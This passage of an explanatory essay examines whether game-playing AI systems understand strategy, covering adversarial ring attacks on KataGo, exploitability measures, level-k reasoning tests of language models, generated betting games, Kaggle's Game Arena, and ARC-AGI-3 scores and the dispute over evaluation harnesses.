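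KataGo, by contrast, misjudges whether a group is about to die, in a position where a beginner might get it right. This is among the first things a Go player learns to judge. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and none of their defended programs met that standard.

KataGo also has trouble with some long but simple plans. Wang and colleagues constructed a position that Black can always win by connecting separate groups. If White plays in one of the gaps, Black fills the other half of that gap. Otherwise, Black connects any two groups. When KataGo played this position against itself, Black lost 40% of the time.

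However, no person has faced an opponent trained against them in this way. Playing a million games at five a day would take about 550 years, and the person would have to forget each game as soon as it ended. The attacker could also use KataGo's network to compute what it would play in any position, which nobody can do with a human brain. If researchers could keep a grandmaster from learning between games and run the same training, they might well find a trick that worked every time.

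But the million games explain how the attacker found the weakness, not why it is so basic. Once Pelrine knew about it, he could exploit it without access to the network. A person who lost to a ring once would probably look for the cause and watch for rings afterwards. A frozen program can't do that, so the nine rounds of training, in which the program could learn from its defeats, are a fairer comparison. It learned to beat the rings it had met but still lost to new ones, whereas Tseng and colleagues say that a novice can easily be told how to defend against the attack.

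People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you measure them. You can still trust the measurement and act on it. KataGo's closest equivalent to measuring is its search, but the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it often repeats the mistake.

Something slightly unusual can also disrupt expert players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with two free stones, worth about 18 points. Shin says in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move in the first game may have lost it a point, but made a month of his preparation useless. He lost that game and won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he still couldn't say with confidence that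 he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

Reports of Shin's wins describe ordinary good play. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that in the second game he followed a standard opening of more than 50 moves without error, then won a fight in the centre. KataGo is strong enough against ordinary play that the best player in the world needed a head start to win this way, yet Pelrine could give an earlier KataGo-based program nine stones and still win by using rings.

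KataGo probably has no general grasp of what keeps a group alive, only a shortcut for judging groups that works very well on the shapes that turn up in normal games. By the definition of strategic understanding used here, it fails when the opponent changes in one particular way. But its judgement of openings, territory and ordinary fights holds up against a wide range of strong opponents, so the evidence doesn't show that this judgement is also a shortcut, or that KataGo doesn't understand Go.

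### What an average win rate leaves out

A program's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose a program beats every ordinary opponent but wins only 3% of its games against people who know the ring attack. If one opponent in 10,000 knows the attack, the program wins 99.99% of its games. If every opponent learns it, the same program wins 3%.

Game theorists use a different measure for the worst case. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, and measures *exploitability* instead. For two players it is:

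e = ½ × [(b₁ − u₁) + (b₂ − u₂)]

Here u₁ is the first player's expected payoff when both players follow their given strategies, and b₁ is the most that player could expect by switching to the best reply while the other player keeps the same strategy. The values u₂ and b₂ are the same quantities for the second player. If e is zero, neither player can gain by switching.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, every player breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, so this average can't be used to compare players. But suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games against this player and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points. If both players use the rock-heavy strategy, u₁ and u₂ are 0, b₁ and b₂ are 0.25, and the exploitability is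 0.25.

Nobody can calculate the best reply to KataGo, so researchers train an attacker and measure how often it wins. KataGo is at least as exploitable as that win rate shows. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports a similar test in a digital card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Ordinary matches had not revealed this gap, though its size is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run.

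Training against a varied group of opponents may make programs harder to exploit, which was the aim of AlphaStar's league. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied two-player contests and found that programs trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a second learning player. However, a newly trained attacker eventually beat every one of them more than half the time.

An attack may also fail because its training stopped too soon. Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker against the improved KataGo and reached 47%, but stopped because of a conference deadline. Judging by eye from the training curve, they thought that about 10,000 days of computation on a single graphics processor, nearly nine times what they had used, might bring it above 90%.

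## Is a language model reasoning about its opponent or recalling a known game?

KataGo learned Go from its own games. A language model is usually trained on what people have written about a game, often including the correct strategy, so when it plays well it may be repeating that advice.

The game "guess two thirds of the average" illustrates the problem. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is about 22, and each further step of this reasoning brings it closer to 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody gains by changing their guess, so 0 is the game's *Nash equilibrium*. Textbooks give this answer and also report that many people guess near 33 or 22, so a model could produce any of these numbers from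 memory.

Zero is also a bad guess in practice. If a group averages 36, the winning number is 24, so a good player has to estimate how far the others have reasoned. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) mentions a benchmark that scores guesses in this game by their distance from the equilibrium of 0. That benchmark would give the winning guess of 24 a lower score than a losing guess of 0.

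Two experiments provide evidence of recall. In one, models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoffs. In the other, researchers changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the best strategy changed, but the models kept playing the well-known strategy. The second result is stronger evidence, because the random payoffs in the first may be harder to work with.

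### Counting the steps

*Level-k reasoning* describes how far a player follows the chain of what each player expects the other to do. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and makes some obvious move. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. A higher level isn't always better, since level 2 is the best reply to a level-1 opponent and playing at level 5 would be a mistake.

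A game can reveal a player's level only if each level chooses a different action. Zhang and Sarkar show how a negotiation game from earlier research can fail this condition. Suppose two players each claim some of five books, and both get nothing if they claim more than five in total. If level 0 claims three, level 1 claims the remaining two, and level 2 then claims three, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0.

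The 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, works much better. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. A level-0 player asks for 20, the maximum. A level-1 player asks for 19 and gets 39 against a level-0 player, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on down to a level-9 player, who asks for 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so a level-10 player asks for 20, just as a level-0 player does.

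But the game is now famous too, so Zhang and Sarkar changed it. In their version, players ask for 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for two less than the opponent, or 8 for one less. Against an opponent who asks for 70, a player gets 70 for asking for 70, 77 for 69 and 92 for 68. Players at levels 0, 1 and 2 therefore ask for 70, 68 and 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. A model that remembered "ask for one less" would choose 69, which doesn't match any level.

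In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated levels without requiring this. They had six older models, including GPT-4o, play 15 small games against one another and calculated which mixture of levels best fitted the models' choices. The average levels were between 0.66 and 1.13. They had good reason to look at levels instead of winnings, because a player who reasons better can still earn less than a naive opponent, even in a game with the same payoffs for both sides.

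However, one of their games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 up defects and the game can't distinguish between them. In any game with two actions, at least two of levels 1, 2 and 3 must choose the same one. Liu and colleagues found that adding levels beyond the first four barely improved the fit, which might reflect the games as much as the models. They also argue that the classic games are free of training-data leakage because each is a class of games rather than a specific case, but their prisoner's dilemma uses the standard textbook payoffs.

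### Told the level, or left to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted an auction and a bargaining game, and built a new game for five players in a ring. Each player asks for an amount up to 20, with a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly three less than the left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly seven more than the right neighbour. From level 0 to level 9, the requests are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that keeps subtracting three goes wrong at level 4, because when the neighbours ask for 11, asking for 8 yields 8 + 10 = 18, while asking for 18 yields 18 + 3 = 21.

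Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro were tested against opponents from level 0 to level 9. Sometimes the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. Otherwise it listed 30 of the opponent's earlier moves, and the model had to infer the level from them. The moves included some random variation, and the table gives results for the setting with the least variation.

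| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score in every row of the first column, usually because it calculated each reply correctly but stopped one level short. These errors began at level 5, when the prompts also switched from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number. Sonnet may have misread the number, so the errors are weak evidence of a limit on how deeply it can reason. The other three models mostly carried out long chains correctly with unfamiliar payoffs, which is hard to explain by memory of the original games.

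The poor results in the second column are harder to interpret, because the answer scored as correct was not always the best reply to the moves the model saw. In the bargaining game, each player demands between 1 and 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. If the opponent's level calls for a demand of 16, only 15 is scored as correct. But under the formula that generated the moves, this opponent demands 16 only about 46% of the time and usually demands less otherwise. Demanding 15 would earn about 5.6 on average and demanding 12 would earn about 8.9, yet a model that chose 12 would score zero.

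The same thing happened at the top level of the modified 11–20 game. In 64 of 80 trials the models asked for 70 where the scoring required 50. Asking for 50 beats a safe 70 only if the opponent asks for 52 at least 83% of the time. Under the formula the opponent does so about 76% of the time, so 70 was the better choice. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow a chain of reasoning when they know the opponent's level, but it probably exaggerates how badly they infer that level from play.

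### Games that nobody has written about

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate the games. The program assembles two-player betting games from parts such as hidden hands, betting rounds, auctions, chances to peek at a card, and conditions that send play down different paths, then writes a rulebook for each. It tests each game with random play and rejects those that run too long, favour one seat too much or contain phases that rarely occur. Of 12,351 attempts, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed widely.

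One of the 50 games uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and between betting rounds can peek at an opposing card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A hand's score is the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king, which makes a king worth less than a queen. A model can't have memorised how to play this game, though its general knowledge of poker may help. Shadarevian and colleagues don't try to exclude that knowledge, because they want to measure how well it transfers to new games.

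They describe each game on five axes, which they calculate by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models:

- *State space* counts the different situations a player can face.
- *Temporal contingency* measures how much the comparison between today's actions depends on later cards and later play.
- *Opponent dependence* measures how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
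- *Information* measures how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- *Precision* measures the cost of a slightly wrong choice, such as betting one step too much.

Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of one deal each, swapping seats under the same conditions. The ratings come from a simple formula:

chip margin = rating of one player − rating of the other + chance

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning 3 chips from an opponent counts as a margin of 6. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B ranked last with −2.56. The expected margin between them is 3.28, so Astra should win about 1.6 chips per deal from Llama. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored too close to Astra to separate from it.

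The ratings also predicted the models' strength in six games of different kinds from the 50, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The ratings remained a good predictor after the researchers controlled for each model's standing on LMArena, a leaderboard of general ability. Strength that carries over this well is unlikely to come from remembering particular games.

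The gap between strong and weak models was widest in games with high temporal contingency. On the eight hardest games, the gap was 1.7 times as wide as on all 50, or 1.35 times as wide after adjusting for the hardest games' higher stakes.

To measure how much knowing the opponent helps, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies as programs for 20 of the games. Other models played against these programs, either with the strategy printed in the rulebook or with no information about it. Seeing the strategy improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips per game (plausible range 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible replies, so they scored each model on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), though sampling error can push a score slightly above 1.

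| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 found nearly perfect replies even though neither the games nor the strategies they faced appear in any textbook. This is strong evidence that they can reason about an opponent whose strategy is described to them. Llama did not measurably benefit from the same information in these five games, so having the strategy in the prompt isn't enough.

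The lower scores against hidden strategies don't show that models are bad at working out an opponent, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, which left them almost nothing to learn from. A player can also do well in a two-player game of this kind without thinking about the particular opponent, since an equilibrium strategy never loses on average to anyone when seats alternate. On 27 games that the researchers solved exactly, the five strongest models broke even against perfect play. Models that wrote more about private cards in their reasoning did better in games where private cards mattered most. There was a similar result for planning, but not for reasoning about the opponent. GENSTRAT is therefore much better evidence that strong models understand new games than that they understand other players.

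### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) took the opposite approach in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* and used one of the most studied games, the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match had repeated rounds, so a player could punish defection later. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

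The models played against one another and against ten standard strategies. The best known of these is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase, and those that scored badly could die out.

As the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25% to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88%, 87% and 96%, and died out in the 75% tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning, not just recalling the literature, because they faced new situations, had different styles, and gave written explanations that showed them adapting.

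The situations were less new than this suggests. The payoffs and the ten programmed strategies are standard. Matches between language models were unusual, but a model saw only its opponent's moves and wasn't told that it was facing another model. Random elements made each match unpredictable, but Tit for Tat was designed for unfamiliar opponents, and a player can follow it without thinking.

Even Gemini's switch to defection has a textbook answer. Let δ be the chance of another round, and suppose the opponent cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects forever. Ignoring the 30-round cap on matches, the expected totals are:

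always cooperate: 3/(1 − δ)

always defect: 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is better when δ, the chance of another round, is above 0.5. With a 10% chance of ending, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. With a 25% chance, the totals are 12 and 8. With a 75% chance, defecting is better, earning 5.33 points against 4. Gemini was right to change its play, but it could have done so by recalling the familiar lesson that short games favour defection.

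The models' different styles show that they weren't all repeating the same learned strategy. But differences in training could also give models different habits, and GPT-4o mini's steady cooperation looks more like a habit than a calculation. Each condition ran only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. Gemini's drop from 77% to 2% is too large to be chance, so it is the study's best evidence that a model was responding to the situation.

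The written explanations contain both reasoning and recall. In one from the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated, which it almost never did there, after miscalculating the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33. This suggests that the calculation influenced its choice. But in the same explanation, Gemini recommends Tit for Tat by name because it has proved effective. Whether written reasoning reflects how a model chooses is a separate question. In another example, Gemini recognises that its opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting, and decides to defect. That opponent ignores what the other player does, so always defecting was the best response, and a rule to defect whenever cooperation breaks down would have worked just as well.

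Changing the payoffs would test this better. If a lone defector got 3.2 points instead of 5, cooperating with the same unforgiving opponent would be better whenever δ was above about 0.09. Even if the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, cooperating would earn an average of 4 points, against 3.53 for defecting. A model relying on "short games favour defection" would still defect, while one that calculated the payoffs might cooperate.

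### Kaggle's Game Arena

Game Arena, a platform run by Google's Kaggle, mostly uses familiar games but has models play one another, so the problems change with the opponent. In a report on ten models from early 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (*Game Arena*, 2026) argue that this complexity rules out rote memorisation. Memory still shaped some of the play. All the models favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed. The models differed most later in the game, where there is much less to memorise, so knowledge of openings probably doesn't explain the gaps between them.

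Rankings changed between games. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but eighth of ten at poker, where GPT-5.2 came first. In poker, the models played 100 hands in a row against the same opponent. They had a full record of earlier hands and saw both players' cards after each one, which gave them much more chance to adapt than a single deal in GENSTRAT. But total winnings reflect both adaptation and generally good play. Comparing early and late hands against the same opponent would help separate the two.

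Game Arena also includes Werewolf, in which players talk and vote to find the secret werewolves among them. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes leading models noticing that a player's votes didn't match that player's public claims. This is a promising kind of evidence because a model can't recall from its training data what a player said two rounds ago. But selected examples don't show how often models notice such mismatches or how much it helps them.

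By November 2026 the platform had expanded to ten games and 39 models. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combine the results so that every game counts equally. These were the leaders on data up to 11 November (8 October for poker):

| Model | Elo rating across ten games |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
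| GPT-5.5 | 284 |

Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of about 59%. Models with similar overall ratings can still differ greatly from game to game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in an earlier release, but Opus won their matches at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one underlying strength can summarise all ten games.

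The choice of games may matter even more when the games are new. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied in GENSTRAT's generated betting games, although Fable's rating there is uncertain because it met few opponents. In Game Arena, Fable ranks ninth and Sonnet 34th, and Sonnet's expected score against Fable is only about 32%. Different prompts and reasoning settings might explain some of the difference between the two results. But a model can look much stronger or weaker depending on which games the testers choose, even when nobody has given it the answers.

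## What does learning an unfamiliar game show?

The models in GENSTRAT had never seen its generated betting games, but each came with a complete rulebook. A tester can make the task harder by withholding the rules, then measure how quickly a system works them out.

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of learning is central to human intelligence. People playing an unfamiliar game try a few things and soon form a *world model*, an internal representation of how a situation works that lets them predict the effects of their actions. Tests of AI have mostly evaluated world models learned from enormous amounts of training data. Ying and colleagues want to test how little experience a system needs to build a new one, which applies Chollet's idea of efficient learning to games. This requires a steady supply of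 games with new underlying structures, since a game stops being unfamiliar once developers can train on it.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on every game people could design for other people to enjoy, and comparing the systems with human players who have had the same experience and time. Nobody can run a test that large, so they built a sample. Language models, with people checking their work, wrote new versions of games from the top charts of Apple's App Store and the Steam store. Seven models that can process images then played short sessions of 100 such games. On most of them, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. They struggled most with games that required learning how things worked, remembering or planning.

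Choosing games from the charts keeps the researchers' taste out of the selection. But the new versions resemble popular games, so knowing the genre helps. The models tested are also several generations old, and scores on another test of unfamiliar games have risen greatly since February.

### A game without instructions

That test is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner.

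*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to keep acquired knowledge from helping the player. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Like Chollet's earlier puzzles, they rely only on a few basic concepts, such as objects and simple physics. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

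The designers also needed a practical definition of a new game. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each need a 1,000-line solution are too similar if a single 900-line program solves both.

There are 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The games in both private sets are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Outside researchers usually have only the public set to work with. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests an agent on the public set's 183 levels.

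### Ten actions against a hundred

The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the AI system took compared with people playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the system also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, where a formula without the square would give 10%. The foundation's official tests stop a run at five times the human number of actions, here 50, so a system that needed 100 would score zero.

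At launch, the human baseline for each level came from the second-best player, and a system could score at most 100% on a level. The foundation changed both rules in April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the second-best player had sometimes just been lucky, and that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get 100% overall. The baseline now comes from the median player who completed the level, and the maximum score for a level is 115%. (The formula in the foundation's paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.) The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

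Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. Suppose a system matches people on the first five levels but takes twice as many actions on the sixth, which earns it 25% on that level. Its score for the game is (15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or about 79%. If it had earned the maximum 115% on each of the first five levels, it would score about 89%. A system that doesn't finish every level can't score more than the weighted share of levels it finished. The overall score is the average over all games.

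Systems that perform very differently can get the same total score. A system could score 25% by finishing every level with twice as many actions as people needed, or by matching people in a quarter of the games and scoring zero in the rest.

Only a model's moves affect its score. Thinking time doesn't count, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning between two moves without penalty. The foundation chose this measure because it allows a direct comparison with people and penalizes blind trial and error. In a small trial competition in 2025, the top two entries both tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

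Once a model has worked out the rules, though, it can still search by trying thousands of plans in its reasoning and playing only the best one. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that the model discovered the rules efficiently than that it understood which plan was best. But search helps little until the model has the right rules, and it can learn those only by using up actions.

### What does "100% solvable by humans" mean?

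The ARC Prize Foundation tested its games on members of the public in San Francisco, and kept a game only if at least two people out of about ten finished it. Its claim that people can solve all of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. In its published results for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The organisers asked players to stop after about 20 minutes, so they might have done better with more time.

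The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed it. A system that scores 100% has therefore matched the typical successful player on every level, which is harder than matching a typical person.

In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum poster momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result. Momom2 argues that the score is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches good human players, and can't show how far a system surpasses them. The complaint about the human figure is fair, but the low AI scores aren't just a result of the measure. A system that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and failed the rest would score 4.8%. With ten levels per game, it would still score 1.8%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, so it was failing most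 of the tutorial levels or taking far too many actions to finish them.

### From half a percent to 81%

These are some of the leading scores on the semi-private games in 2026, all with the foundation's own harness:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
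| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

In May the foundation reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the mistakes. The most common was identifying what single actions did but not how they fitted together. In cd82, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint to copy the picture.

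The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Pong and Frogger. GPT-5.5 suspected that the game ls20 was like Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, because there seemed to be a paddle and bricks at the top. The game was actually about key combinations, so the model wasted moves it needed to learn the real rules. Playing the textbook strategy after someone has changed the payoffs is the same kind of error.

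By July, models were doing much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers hadn't seen a model do. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

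OpenAI's own figure for the second result was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received and 99.99% in the published post, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The foundation's results suggest an innocent explanation for most of the difference, since Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. The 99.9% score is the best of several runs.

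The foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with a harness that preserved its reasoning. It scored 70.3% without that harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with such a harness and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

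### Which harness is fair?

The standard harness gives every model the same short instructions and no tools, and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI and the foundation had been arguing about this since July.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Noqta explains that the model could see that it had moved a purple block but no longer had its reason for moving it. Once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, which held some of the discoveries that had been hardest to make. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score rose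 from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote about a sixth as much text per game.

Both of those scores come from the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's official 7.8%, but the last two scores come from the harder semi-private games. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5. OpenAI's experiment shows that the settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the same games.

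The foundation worries most that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. To show how little a public score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. It also prefers to test every company's model under the same conditions, and argues that a truly general system won't need a special harness for each new kind of task.

The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that success with an engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its best-known evidence is a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The foundation then tested the harness on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to see. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness and 0% without one. On BP35, it scored 0% both with and without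 the harness.

The harness was built for three other games, so it carried over to one new game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35. That is a weaker result than the foundation suggests. BP35 is also very hard for people. Only two of fourteen finished it, compared with six of twelve for TR87, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. The result is good evidence that scores from a few games can't show how general a harness is.

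The foundation also takes the 97.1% score as proof that models can read the grid well enough, since Opus 4.6 needed only the right strategy on TR87. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning on ARC-AGI-3. The TR87 result shows that the grid format isn't a barrier in every game, but it might still be one in others.

Chollet's reply to OpenAI in July narrowed the dispute. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings makes comparisons less equal, and thought this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. By September the foundation was publishing results for both harnesses. These are Astra's, the last row of them from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from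 a harness, not the model*:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | – | 96.7% |

More reasoning helped Astra a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness and reasoning at its maximum setting. With reasoning off, there was presumably little hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so much of its benefit may have come from keeping a better record of the game. TNW reports that in games Astra solved with both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

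Remembering why you made your last move isn't knowledge about a particular game, and the human players could do it too. So 99.9% is the more informative score for judging what Astra can do. The 62.7% score is better for ranking models under equal conditions, although even those conditions favour models that write good notes. Many reports, including TNW's first one, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The matching figure was 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

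The distinction between general and custom harnesses may become less clear. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors won the foundation's 2026 prize for the best paper. Their system gives a model a complete history of the game and lets it search that history with code. They developed it for ARC-AGI-3, but a searchable record would be useful for almost any long task. The foundation expects the best ideas from custom harnesses to become standard features of models.

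### What does a perfect score prove?

A model that scores 100% can discover the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games about as efficiently as the people who manage to solve them. The leading models couldn't do this in May, so the gain is real and very fast. Memory of particular games can't easily explain it, because the scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish.

Practice on similar games is a more plausible explanation. The foundation believes that similar practice helped models on its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. It suggests that developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. As evidence, it points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in one of the earlier puzzles. Those are the colours the puzzles use, but the prompt didn't include them.

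Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3, because the newer models came out after its format was public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this fits training on that genre of puzzle, though these results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

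The foundation's competition also suggests that a high score doesn't require general intelligence, because a small purpose-built system can get one. Entrants could build their systems specially for these games, but had to run them offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the competition's hidden games. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the runners-up, reports that they finished 1.4 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams. The $700,000 prize for a perfect score is still unclaimed.

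The evidence for Astra is stronger, because nobody built it only for these games. It also came first in GENSTRAT's betting games, which look nothing like coloured grids. So it probably has some general ability to learn new games, even if practice on similar games accounts for part of its score.

Astra also cost much more per game than the human players. Its 62.7% score cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players about $15 a game, plus $5 for each one they finished. The price of running models will probably fall, but for now a measure that included these costs would give people a large lead.

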